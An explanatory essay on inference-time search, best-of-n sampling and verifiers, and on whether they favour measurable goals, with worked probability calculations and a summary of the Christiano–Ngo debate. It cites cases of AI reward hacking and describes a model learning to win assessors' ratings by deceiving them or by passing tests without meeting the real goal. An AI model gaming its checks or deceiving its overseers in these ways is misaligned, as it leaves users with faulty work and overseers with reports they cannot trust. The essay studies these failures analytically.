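# Inference-time search, verifiers and the advantage of checkable goals

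## The worry about measurable goals and the hope placed in written instructions

Inference-time compute is the computation a trained AI model uses to answer a request, as opposed to the computation used to train it. A language model can use more of it by writing many answers to the same request, searching through partial answers, or writing out a long chain of reasoning before its final answer. Developers now rely heavily on these methods, which seem to help most on problems where a program can check whether an answer is right.

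That pattern is related to an older worry in AI safety that machine learning has a measurability bias, meaning that it gives an advantage to goals that are easy to measure. Language models appeared to ease the worry because a user can state a goal in ordinary words without turning it into a number. Extra computation at answering time may bring the bias back.

### Ways of spending more computation on an answer

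Suppose the organiser of a club newsletter asks a language model for a function that removes duplicates from a list of email addresses. The model could write one program, or it could write twenty different ones, because it picks each word partly at random. Drawing several answers is called sampling. If something then scores the twenty programs and the organiser receives only the top one, the procedure is best-of-n sampling, with n equal to twenty.

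A verifier is whatever does the scoring, and some verifiers are much more trustworthy than others. A proof checker is the most exact kind. If the organiser had specified mathematically what the function must do, and the model had supplied a proof with each program, a proof checker could check every step and would reject any program that broke the specification. The specification itself might still be wrong, for example by treating Ana@club.org and ana@club.org as two people. Programmers more often use a test suite, which runs the program on, say, five short lists and compares the results with the expected ones. Tests are objective and easy to run, but a program that passes on all five lists can still fail on a sixth. The share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts is its false-positive rate.

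Reward models, which developers train to predict how highly people or another source would rate an answer, are even more fallible, as are general language models acting as judges. Both can score almost anything, including work that no test covers, but it is hard to predict where they will make mistakes. Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* quotes Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, on experiments with several ways of choosing among independent attempts. Anthropic's researchers tried taking the most common answer, asking a second copy of the model to check the work, and applying a learned scoring function. Taking the most common answer requires no judgement of quality, but it only works if one can tell whether two answers are the same, so it suits arithmetic problems better than essays.

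Best-of-n sampling works only if at least one of the twenty programs is correct and the verifier finds it. Coverage is the share of tasks for which at least one generated answer is correct. It can rise quickly with more attempts. If one attempt in ten succeeds and the attempts are independent, twenty attempts will include a success about 88 per cent of the time. The selection gap is the difference in quality between the best answer generated and the answer the system returns. With good tests, the gap for the newsletter function should be small. If the organiser also wants a friendly note telling subscribers about the change, twenty drafts will probably include a very good one, but no quick check will reliably pick it out.

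The function is a checkable task because a reliable verifier that takes little compute is available when the model answers. The note is an open-ended task, with many acceptable versions and no reliable automatic verifier. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), a Microsoft study, treats a correct answer among a model's samples as a sign that stronger verification could still improve the model's results.

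Search brings the verifier in earlier, scoring half-written programs so that the weak ones can be dropped and the promising ones extended. Long reasoning may involve no separate verifier. The model writes a long series of intermediate steps, in which it may try an approach, find an error and start again. However, developers commonly teach this skill by reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. The model attempts a very large number of problems, a program marks each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempt that passed more likely. In that case, the check has already influenced how the model reasons before the organiser types anything. Longer reasoning is also not reliably better, since in the Microsoft comparison of reasoning models, the ones that wrote more were not always more accurate.

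### Christiano's argument from trial and error

The worry about measurement predates this work. *What failure looks like* (2019), an influential essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, starts from an everyday contrast between persuading someone and helping them decide. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many appeals and keep the ones that work, or can build a predictive model of Bob and search for whatever will persuade him. Neither method works for someone who wants to help Bob figure out whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick signal shows whether the help succeeded. The helper has to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well.

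Christiano contrasts persuading a person with helping that person figure out what is true. His other examples include reducing reported crimes versus preventing crime, and raising someone's reported life satisfaction versus helping them live a good life. People already find the measurable version of each goal easier. Christiano claims that machine learning will widen the gap because it lets people try a huge number of strategies and search enormous spaces of possible actions. Testing a thousand more appeals on Bob, for example, would greatly help someone trying to persuade him, but it would not obviously help a friend who wanted him to think clearly. A trial that selected messages by how readers react would directly test the claim about persuasion.

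*Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) sets out the rest of the argument, which is about society. People design measurable proxies for what they care about and deploy AI systems to pursue them in law enforcement, legislation and the market. The systems gain influence. Eventually the proxies diverge from the real goals, and by then people can no longer take that influence back. The argument assumes that nobody has found a satisfactory way to make AI systems try to do what their operators intend.

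Clarke's example of this problem among humans is CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime and police activity, and that influences officers' promotion and pay. At one point the reported crime rate in New York was down 80 per cent, while officers in interviews put the true fall at about 40 per cent. Clarke took these figures from a podcast, so they are more useful as an illustration than as a measurement. Clarke suspects that AI systems could do worse than police departments, because human institutions have correctives such as checks and balances and common sense, and people who tamper with the figures tend to get caught.

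Christiano's mechanism depends on a quick signal and a very large number of attempts. Twenty programs for a newsletter provide the signal but are hardly a very large number of attempts. Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards provides both, so it is a closer match to what Christiano described.

### Ngo's reply, and what remained in dispute

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied in January 2021. Ngo doubted much of the social story, because most institutions seemed very slow to optimise anything and the largest technology companies had enough cash in reserve to resist a race to the bottom. The part of the reply most relevant to language models was about generality. People learn new tasks from a few examples and can follow even vague instructions. Ngo argued that as AI systems become more general, they will become easier to train towards vague targets too, which weakens the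 case that they will chase metrics. A system flexible enough to do the damage Christiano described should also be flexible enough to learn a nuanced goal. If it instead learned the wrong goal and deceived people about it, that would be serious, but it would be the familiar problem of a misaligned agent and would have little to do with measurement.

Christiano answered that the trained system may understand perfectly well what it is doing, and that it is the developers who work by trial and error. Because they do not know how their systems work inside, they can only choose among them by the results they can see.

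Ngo proposed that developers would train systems to follow a wide range of instructions on short tasks, and that the habit would carry over to long ones. Christiano accepted that behaviour might well carry over from short tasks to long ones, but thought it "completely unclear" that this implies systems can "generalize from the measurable to the unmeasurable". For example, a system that had learned to produce whatever an assessor rates highly after a week might do the same over ten years.

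The central question is whether training teaches a system to follow instructions or to do what the person giving them would rate highly. Both lead to the same behaviour whenever that person can see clearly what happened. Christiano argues that training could favour the second because it earns at least as much reward, and more wherever the assessor can be deceived. Ngo argues that training could favour the first because a system will be poor at deceiving people for most of its training but will see instructions throughout, so its motives should form around them. Neither had experiments that could settle the question. Christiano's own estimates of the chance of a good outcome, if people really tried, ranged from "at least 25% or 50%" when arguing with pessimists to at most 50% or 75% when arguing with optimists.

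Ngo later stopped fully endorsing the original criticism because he had misread Christiano as talking only about narrow systems. The disagreement about generalisation remained.

In the same exchange, Ngo separated signals cheap enough to use in training from the slower, more expensive judgements that people can make about a system already in use. Society can put several orders of magnitude more effort into judging a deployed system than into marking one training example, and a system that has never trained against those judgements will not have learned to game them. Christiano expected the difference to be smaller. Whoever is right, best-of-n sampling has to use the cheap signals, because a verifier that picks among twenty answers must run twenty times for every request, usually in seconds and for very little money, which rules out the careful evaluation Ngo relied on.

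### Stating the goal in words

Two years later, language models had made the idea of following vague instructions much more concrete. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2023) make the fullest case for optimism in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They use "language agent" to mean a program that repeatedly calls a language model and stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. They argue that such agents "bypass" the problem of misspecified rewards, because nobody encodes the agent's objective in a mathematical function.

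Their examples come from earlier reinforcement learning. Researchers who wanted a system to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the red brick over. In a boat-racing game, a system that earned points for hitting targets along the course circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets, and never finished the race. With a language agent, one would simply write "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" and rely on the model's common sense to work out the plan. They point out that a model like GPT-4 can distinguish flipping a brick from stacking it.

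They give this a lot of weight. They combine it with two other advantages they see in language agents to make illustrative calculations, in which the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI falls from about 10 per cent to 1.9 per cent, or even 0.05 per cent. These figures come from reductions they assumed rather than measured in experiments.

In 2023, Christiano also saw promise in agents that work through a task in steps people can read. Christiano noted that each step could be one a human would rate highly given the goal, so developers would not have to specify a measurable target. Critics in the same discussion doubted that developers would keep building agents this way. They expected more end-to-end reinforcement learning on complicated tasks, with less of the reasoning written in readable steps.

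A prompted goal is one that a user gives to a model in ordinary language. In the newsletter example, the organiser wrote "so that nobody receives the newsletter twice", and a capable model can infer from this that capital letters should not matter. Nobody had to formalise the purpose, which is a real advantage over the Lego reward. However, PromptRiskDB's *Natural Language Underspecifies Goals*, an entry in a catalogue of AI risks, reproduces a passage according to which natural language is a richer way to specify goals than a hand-built objective function but still leaves them underspecified. For instance, the organiser's sentence does not settle what to do about a subscriber with two addresses.

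Writing an agent's goal as a sentence also doesn't fully "bypass" the problem, because developers typically train the model that processes the sentence partly on human ratings. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves describe how ratings can reward the wrong behavior. One system that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hold its arm between the camera and the ball, which looked like success to the people assessing it.

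### Dantzig's diet

Grue_Slinky's *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019) raises a different objection, accepting that optimisers chase measures but denying that this does much harm. It argues from history that people try a new method on everything, soon notice where it gives silly answers, and stop using it there. Its example is George Dantzig, the mathematician who devised the simplex algorithm, a practical method for finding the best solution to a problem with linear constraints.

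Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) tells the story in Dantzig's own words. In the early 1950s his doctor advised him to lose weight, and he decided to let a computer choose his meals. The program had data on more than 500 foods and a limit of 1,500 calories a day. Because diets leave people hungry, Dantzig told it to maximise the feeling of fullness, which he measured as the weight of the food minus the weight of its water.

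The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. The data listed vinegar as containing no water, so it scored as very filling by the program's measure. Dantzig ruled that vinegar was not a food. The next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor said that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig capped the cubes at three. The program then proposed two pounds of bran a day and, after he capped the bran, two pounds of blackstrap molasses. His wife, Anne, then took a few good ideas from the menus and put him on a diet she devised, and he lost 22 pounds.

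The story partly supports Grue_Slinky, since nobody drank the vinegar and a person with good judgement eventually set the objective aside. But the faults were also enormous and obvious before the meal. A diet lacking a nutrient that nobody had yet thought to list would not have looked absurd. George Stigler, the economist whose data Dantzig had used for an earlier diet calculation, warned in 1945 that a precise account of human nutritional needs lay far in the future. Conversable Economist makes a similar point, that results can be deeply flawed in ways that are not obvious. Repairing one fault could also lead to another, as capping the bran only made the program switch to molasses.

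Commenters on Grue_Slinky's post raised another difference. Dantzig could decline his computer's recommendation, whereas later systems may act before anyone has checked their output. The newsletter function could fail in an obvious way or a hidden one. A program that stores the right output for the five test lists is like the vinegar, because anyone who reads the code will reject it. A program that doesn't account for capital letters is more like the missing nutrient, because it passes the tests but sends a few subscribers two copies.

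### Why choosing among attempts reopens the question

A prompt can state a goal without a score, but choosing among twenty answers requires a score or some other rule. In the newsletter case, the rule comes from the tests. All twenty programs reflect the model's reading of the organiser's whole sentence, including its purpose, but the choice among them depends only on their results on five lists. This usually does no harm, because programs that pass tests tend to be better. It does harm when a bad program passes and a good one fails, which would happen here if whoever wrote the tests had assumed that capital letters matter. With a bad enough score and hard enough selection, the result is overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls. How soon that happens depends on the statistics of the verifier's errors.

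The natural solution is to give the verifier written instructions too, by showing a second model the organiser's request and asking which program serves it best. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest something close to this as a safety measure. A trusted older model would grade every plan for effectiveness and danger, and a failing grade would stop the agent and trigger an investigation. If the agent instead kept writing plans until one passed, the procedure would favour plans that look good to the grader. Christiano's distinction between following an instruction and earning a high rating for it would then apply while the model is answering as well as during training.

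None of this shows that extra computation must hurt vague goals. A model that reasons for longer may use the time to work out what the organiser actually wants, and may notice the capital letters for that very reason. A judge with modest errors may be good enough for choosing among twenty drafts. Theory leaves room for either result, and people who say that search favours the measurable may have any of three different claims in mind:

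1. Extra inference-time compute improves checkable work more than open-ended work. The organiser's function gets better with twenty attempts, and the note to subscribers barely does.
2. The system pursues the check in place of the stated goal. The function passes its tests and people still receive two newsletters.
3. People hand over, or come to favour, the work that can be checked. The organiser automates the mailing list, and in time the club puts its effort into delivery figures and less into whether the newsletter is worth reading.

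Each of these claims could be true without the others. A system could improve unevenly and still do exactly what its user asked, and open-ended work might still improve in absolute terms. Christiano allowed for this, and thought people could benefit enormously from AI while losing influence relative to it. Conversely, a system might heavily game its checks in the tasks where extra compute seems to help most, in which case part of the measured improvement would not be real. Benchmark scores can provide evidence about uneven improvement, but detecting a system that pursues the check instead of the user's goal requires a second, better measure of what the user wanted.

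Benchmarks are least able to test the claim about what people hand over, and Christiano and Ngo disagreed about how it applies to institutions. Christiano held that organisations with easily measured goals tend to outcompete the rest and so control a growing share of resources. Ngo thought this was true only where success depends on someone else's attention to a metric. In Ngo's example, a company that maximises revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims for growth it can sustain. Evidence on this question has to come from what firms and users do with these systems.

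## What selection can gain in theory

The chance that best-of-n sampling returns a correct answer is easy to calculate under simple assumptions. The results explain much of the apparent advantage of checkable tasks, but some of the assumptions fail easily, and the conclusions can then change a lot.

### Coverage, and a check that makes no mistakes

Suppose the newsletter organiser now wants a harder program, one that merges three old membership lists, and the model gets it right on only 5 per cent of attempts. Call this success rate p. A single attempt fails with probability 1 - p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 - p)^n, so coverage is

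1 - (1 - p)^n

With p = 0.05 and n = 100, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent, so coverage is 99.4 per cent. In the best case for inference-time compute, the tests pass every correct program and no wrong one, and the organiser receives a working program 99.4 per cent of the time, even though each attempt has a 95 per cent chance of being wrong.

It is fair to assume that repeated attempts at one task are independent, but the assumption fails when the formula uses a success rate averaged across tasks of varying difficulty. Say the model succeeds on 10 per cent of attempts at half of the organiser's tasks and never succeeds at the other half. Its average is still 5 per cent, but coverage can't rise above 50 per cent. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that for a given average, any variation in difficulty makes coverage lower than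 the formula predicts. The error can be large. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, had an average success rate of 27 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would give 96 per cent coverage. The success rates measured for individual problems give 61 per cent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

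Variation in task difficulty also slows progress. If p is 0.05 for all tasks, every 14 or so additional attempts halve the chance that all attempts fail. When difficulty varies widely, the share of unsolved tasks tends to fall as a power of n. If it falls as 1/√n, for example, each halving requires four times as many attempts in total.

### A check that passes some wrong answers

Now suppose the test suite passes all correct programs and 5 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 are correct and all 50 pass. About 47 or 48 of the 950 wrong programs also pass, so only 51 per cent of the programs that pass are correct. Drawing 10,000 programs gives ten times as many of each kind, so the proportion stays the same. If the tests pass 20 per cent of wrong programs, 190 of the 950 pass, and only 21 per cent of the passing programs are correct.

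Iyengar gives an exact formula for the probability of returning a correct answer when the system picks at random among those that pass. Let a be the probability that an attempt is correct and passes, and s the probability that it passes at all. Then the probability of success after n attempts is

(a/s) × (1 - (1 - s)^n)

The second factor is the chance that anything passes, which approaches 1. The first is the share of passing answers that are right, which is the ceiling. For the membership program, the formula gives the following chances of success:

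| Attempts | No wrong programs pass | 5% of wrong programs pass | 20% of wrong programs pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 19% |
| 100 | 99% | 51% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 51% | 21% |

At ten attempts, the test suite with a 5 per cent false-positive rate does nearly as well as the perfect one. Iyengar proves that the loss from wrongly accepted answers is at most n times the false-positive rate, where n is the number of attempts, so with a small budget a decent check performs much like a perfect one. The ceiling on performance only becomes visible with more attempts.

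Before testing, the odds that a program is right are 1 to 19. Passing the tests multiplies those odds by the pass rate for correct programs divided by the pass rate for wrong ones. That ratio is 20 here, so the odds become 20 to 19. More attempts change neither the starting odds nor the ratio. For a passing program to have a 90 per cent chance of being right, the organiser would need a suite that passes only about 0.6 per cent of wrong programs, or a better model. With a model that is right half the time, the original suite already gives 95 per cent. For this reason, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) argues that a weak model sometimes cannot match one attempt by a stronger model, however many attempts it makes.

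Rejecting correct answers does less damage than accepting wrong ones. If a proof checker never accepts a wrong proof but times out on half of the correct ones, the model needs about twice as many attempts to reach the same chance of success, and further attempts can still bring that chance arbitrarily close to 100%.

A second check can raise the ceiling a lot, but only if it catches wrong programs that the first check passes. Suppose the organiser requires each program to pass two suites, each with a 5 per cent false-positive rate. If their errors are independent, only 0.25 per cent of wrong programs pass both, and the ceiling rises from 51 to 95 per cent. If both suites contain the same mistaken assumption about capital letters, the same wrong programs pass both, and the ceiling stays at 51 per cent.

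The same problem arises when a developer has a model judge an answer several times and takes the majority verdict. For example, a judge might accept any correct answer 90 per cent of the time. Of the wrong answers, 40 per cent might be plausible, and the judge accepts each of those 60 per cent of the time and never accepts the others. A single call then accepts 24 per cent of wrong answers. The majority of a very large number of calls accepts every correct answer but also every plausible wrong one, which is 40 per cent of wrong answers. If the model producing the answers is right half the time, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 79 to 71 per cent. Iyengar's condition for this fall is that repetition multiplies false acceptances by more than it multiplies true ones.

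### When the false-positive rate moves

So far the false-positive rate has been a constant. In practice it depends on the task and on where the developer sets the pass mark.

Many verifiers give a score, so the developer can raise the pass mark. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses the effect of this for a single request with right and wrong answers. With unlimited computation, the ceiling on accuracy depends on how many times more likely a correct answer is than a wrong one to reach the very highest scores. If that ratio levels off at 20 as the pass mark rises, the ceiling for the membership program is again 51 per cent. If it levels off at 200, the ceiling is 91 per cent, and if it grows without limit, the ceiling is 100 per cent. A stricter pass mark can therefore make a mediocre verifier effective, provided that its most confident judgements are its most reliable.

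Their second result limits what experiments can show. Accuracy depends on how well the verifier weeds out the worst answers when there are few attempts, and on how well it ranks the best ones when there are many. A verifier can be good at one and poor at the other. Dorner and colleagues prove that an accuracy curve still rising at some budget is usually compatible with one verifier that would eventually reach perfect accuracy and another that would improve no further. Experimenters therefore can't tell from a trial that stops at 20 attempts what would happen at 2,000, unless they know something about the verifier's top scores.

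Difficulty also matters because the requests that remain after many failed attempts are mostly hard ones, and a program that passes on a hard request is less likely to be correct. Suppose half of the organiser's requests are easy, with a success rate of 50 per cent, and half are hard, with a success rate of 1 per cent. The tests pass 5 per cent of wrong programs on both, and the system returns the first program that passes. On the first attempt, 87 per cent of passing programs are correct. After ten attempts have failed the tests, nearly all the remaining requests are hard, and only about 18 per cent of the programs that pass next are correct. Stroebl and colleagues offer this explanation for their finding that, in coding tasks, solutions that needed more attempts were more often false positives.

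The later attempts still add some correct programs, but whether they are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If a faulty program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, an attempt is worthwhile only when at least 80 per cent of passing programs are correct. Here the figure is 81 per cent on the second attempt and 71 per cent on the third, so the system should stop after two attempts, even if the amount of computation doesn't matter.

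Variation in the false-positive rate can have the opposite effect. Suppose, for tasks like the membership program with its 5 per cent success rate, that the tests are perfect for half the tasks and pass 10 per cent of wrong programs for the rest. The average false-positive rate is still 5 per cent, but the ceiling is now 67 per cent, because unlimited attempts always succeed where the tests are perfect. A single average rate can therefore make the prospects look worse than they are, or better if the tests are weakest on the hardest tasks.

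### Voting when there is no check

Some systems have no verifier and return the most common answer among their attempts. Bay and Yearick's analysis of this method starts from the fact that, with enough attempts, the winner of the vote is the answer the model gives most often. Voting then solves exactly the problems where that answer is right. The share of such problems is a ceiling on accuracy that does not depend on n, the number of attempts.

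Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 30 per cent of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time. As the number of attempts grows, coverage (the chance that at least one attempt is correct) approaches 100 per cent, while the accuracy of the vote approaches zero. If no single wrong answer appeared more than 10 per cent of the time, the vote would be right almost every time, given enough attempts. Voting can therefore work even when the model is right less than half the time, as long as the correct answer is more common than any single wrong answer.

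Bay and Yearick measured the difference on a public log of 500 competition mathematics problems, with 256 attempts at each by a very small Llama model. At least one attempt was correct on 88 per cent of the problems. Voting raised accuracy from about 27 per cent for a single attempt to 45 per cent by about 64 attempts, then levelled off. Overall accuracy did not fall with more attempts, so the paper's title slightly overstates this result. Additional votes harm accuracy on individual problems with a popular wrong answer, but gains on other problems can hide this.

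The proof assumes that all attempts come from one fixed distribution. Changing the prompt or mixing in another model alters the distribution and could raise the ceiling. Bay and Yearick proposed testing whether more varied sampling raises the ceiling, but did not run the experiment. Voting also needs answers that can match, so it can't be used for the organiser's note to subscribers.

### Graded quality

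The note has no correct version, only better and worse ones, so it needs a different calculation. Let each draft have a true quality and a score from some verifier, and put both on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Let r be the correlation between them. If quality and score follow a joint normal distribution, a draft with score x has an expected quality of r times x. Best-of-n returns the draft with the highest score, so

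expected gain in quality = r × (expected maximum of n normal draws)

The expected maximum is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. It grows slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. A correlation of 0.9 might describe a task with an excellent check, while 0.2 might describe a task where the score is only a weak guide.

| Drafts | Gain when r = 0.9 | Gain when r = 0.2 | Difference |
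|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.38 | 0.31 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 2.26 | 0.50 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 2.92 | 0.65 | 2.27 |

The well-measured task gains 4.5 times as much as the other at every budget, but the absolute difference between their gains doubles between 10 drafts and 1,000. The bias towards measurable goals therefore grows if it is judged by the difference, but not if it is judged by the ratio. The difference is probably the relevant measure if people compare what they can now get done on each kind of task.

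More computation is a poor substitute for a better score. The weak score would need a few hundred billion drafts to match what the good score achieves with 10, but raising r from 0.2 to 0.4 would double the gain without any more drafts.

This model measures gains in standard deviations of quality, which implicitly assumes that drafts vary equally in both tasks. A weak score can still produce a large improvement if the language model's notes to subscribers differ far more in quality than its programs do, but even a perfect judge can gain little if the notes are all about equally good. The mathematics doesn't establish which case is more common in open-ended work.

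Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call the shortfall in this model regressional Goodhart. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In the regressional version, the score is the true quality plus random noise, so a draft with a very high score probably has both high quality and lucky noise, and its quality is predictably lower than its score suggests. Any inexact measure has this problem. The other versions they describe have a further cause: extreme scores may come from a region where the usual relationship between score and quality no longer holds, intervening may break that relationship, or another agent may exploit the measure.

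Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that when quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of score raises expected quality by the variance of quality divided by the variance of the score. This fraction is the square of r, the correlation between score and quality. With r = 0.9, 81 per cent of the apparent improvement is real. With r = 0.2, only 4 per cent is real, though the rest is disappointing rather than harmful.

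So if this kind of noise were the only problem, harder selection would always improve true quality as long as r was above zero, even with a poor score. Gao and colleagues point out that the declines they observed in their experiments must therefore have another cause.

### Qualities the score leaves out

One cause is that people want several things from an answer and the score measures only some of them. Suppose the organiser picks the note that a model predicts the most subscribers will open, but also wants the note to be candid about the mailing mistakes. The same formula applies to candour, using candour's correlation with the score. If that correlation is zero, selection doesn't change expected candour. If it is -0.3, because breezy notes get opened more, expected candour falls by 0.46 standard deviations with 10 drafts, 0.75 with 100 and 0.97 with 1,000.

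Whether the organiser ends up worse off depends on how much candour matters. If the score has a correlation of 0.9 with the note's appeal, the gain in appeal outweighs the loss of candour unless the organiser gives candour more than three times the weight of appeal. More drafts make the net gain or loss larger but do not change which of the two it is.

Whether selection helps or harms a quality that isn't measured depends on the sign of its correlation with the measured one, among the drafts this model writes. Good qualities often go together. A program that passes more tests, for example, is likely to be better in untested ways too, and if so, selecting on the tests also improves those. Christiano's worry is most plausible where the two qualities trade off against each other, and a person who never measures the neglected quality will not notice the trade-off.

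### How far best-of-n can move a model

Best-of-n can make any particular answer at most n times as likely as it is in a single draw, because an answer must be among the n draws to be selected. If the model writes a certain kind of disastrous note once in a million drafts, best-of-100 returns one at most once in ten thousand runs.

Researchers usually express the overall shift as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. This takes the answers that the new procedure returns and averages the logarithm of how many times likelier it has made them. For best-of-n it is at most

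log n - (n - 1)/n

with natural logarithms. To see where this comes from, rank all possible answers by score and let u be an answer's position, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. An ordinary draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The highest of n draws lands at position u with density n × u^(n-1). The logarithm of this is log n plus (n - 1) times log u, and log u averages -1/n for the winning answer, which gives the formula. It comes to 1.4 for 10 answers, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000.

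Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. Many papers, including Gao and colleagues' study, had used it as an exact value. The counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. With many draws, best-of-n almost always returns the better one, and the divergence approaches log 2, about 0.69, while the formula keeps rising without limit. The two differ because the derivation above assumes no ties, and a model with two possible answers produces ties constantly. For long texts, where the same answer hardly ever appears twice, the formula is close to exact.

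Reinforcement learning has no comparable limit, because each update starts from the model the previous update produced. A verifier with a rare but serious fault is therefore safer in best-of-20 than as a reward in a long training run.

### Rare, large errors

The normal model also assumes that huge errors in the score are extremely rare. If they are merely uncommon, selecting from many drafts gains much less. Suppose the score has a correlation of 0.9 with quality, except that one draft in a thousand contains a phrase that makes the verifier give it top marks regardless. These faulty drafts are of average quality, and one wins whenever it appears. Among 10 drafts, the chance of having one is 1 per cent, and the expected gain is 1.37, almost the same as before. Among 100, the chance is nearly 10 per cent and the gain is 2.04. Among 1,000, the chance is 63 per cent and the gain falls to 1.07.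 Among 10,000, a faulty draft is nearly certain to win and selection gains almost nothing, which is a simple case of overoptimisation.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that demanding ever higher scores brings expected quality back to the ordinary average if the error in the score is heavy-tailed enough and the true quality is not. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. With such errors, an extreme score is nearly always the result of one extreme error. With normally distributed errors, a very high score usually takes both high quality and a large error in its favour, so expected quality keeps rising with the score. Kwa and colleagues also prove that expected quality rises without limit if the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper bound.

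They then looked at two open reward models and found score distributions that were mostly consistent with light tails. This is somewhat reassuring, but two models is a small sample, and a reward model can give reasonable scores to ordinary text and still have faults that random sampling rarely finds.

Both proofs assume that error and quality are independent, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to be false in practice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They also find that which form applies depends on the tail of the error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption. In one of its examples, large errors tend to occur where true quality is low, and optimising the measure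 drives quality to zero. A lighter tail on the error makes quality fall faster in that example, so the tail alone does not determine the outcome. The equivalent change in the toy calculation above would be to make the faulty drafts bad instead of average, which would push the expected gain below zero.

### What can be guaranteed with an imperfect reward

In practice a developer rarely knows the shape of a verifier's errors, and may know only their average size on the model's ordinary answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask what best-of-n can guarantee in that situation. Write E for the average squared error of the reward model, and C for a number that is large when the model rarely produces the good answers one hopes to find. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall from those good answers is at most

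C/n + √(n × E)

The first term falls with n because more attempts are more likely to include a good answer. The second term rises with n because, by the earlier bound on best-of-n, selection can make any answer up to n times as likely, including those on which the reward model is most wrong. The average squared error among returned answers can therefore be up to n times E.

With C = 10 and E = 0.0001, on a scale where quality runs from 0 to 1, the guarantee is best at about 160 attempts, where the shortfall is at most 0.19. At 10,000 attempts the second term alone equals 1, so the guarantee no longer limits the shortfall. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss grows as the square root of n times E, so the second term is not just a weakness of the proof.

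More drafts always helped in the normal model because it spreads errors evenly over good and bad answers. The guarantee has to hold even if the errors are concentrated on rare bad answers that score well, which selection tends to find. Most real verifiers probably fall somewhere between these two cases, and a developer who cannot tell where has reason to keep n moderate.

Huang and colleagues propose a more cautious method that avoids the decline. It sets a threshold from the scores of a first batch, then draws again and, instead of taking the top score, accepts an answer with a probability that depends on how far its score exceeds the threshold. A separate setting controls how strongly the method favours high scores, so generating more answers doesn't make it rely more on the reward model. They prove that the method's guarantee does not get worse as n grows, and that with the right setting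 the guarantee is about as good as any method can achieve. But the right setting depends on C and E, which the developer may not know. No method can get below a floor of about √(C × E), because selection can't extract information that the reward model lacks.

### Search over unfinished answers

All of these results concern choosing among finished answers. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, distinguish this from searching over partial answers and from extending a single line of reasoning, and warn against treating the three as one method run with different amounts of computation. When a verifier scores each step, its mistakes can accumulate. If it wrongly discards the only promising path 2 per cent of the time at each step, that path survives 50 steps only 36 per cent of the time. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* studies whether backtracking can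 reduce this kind of amplification. Search can also save a great deal of computation by abandoning bad attempts early, so its overall effect could be positive or negative.

The formulas fit long reasoning even less well. A model that corrects its own mistake changes its success rate p, which every calculation above holds fixed. These calculations therefore don't rule out large gains from long reasoning on tasks that have no verifier.

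### Training with and without verification

Verification can also matter when a model is learning to use long answers well. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of teaching this. In verifier-free training, the model imitates n correct worked solutions from an expert. In verifier-based training, an annotator grades n of the model's own attempts, and the developer uses the grades for reinforcement learning or to train a verifier for search. The model may write up to H tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It earns one point for every token left when it reaches the correct answer, so the score rewards speed as well as correctness.

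Setlur and colleagues prove that imitation can fall short of the best achievable score by an amount that grows as H/√n, while the shortfall for a simple verifier-based method is at most of order H/n. If the number of training examples, n, grows in proportion to H, imitation's shortfall grows as √H and the verifier-based method's stays roughly constant. Ignoring constants, the shortfalls are 100 points and 1 point when H and n are both 10,000, and 200 points and 1 point when both are 40,000. Imitation struggles because correct solutions vary so much in length and style that a limited number of examples does not show which differences matter, whereas marks show this directly.

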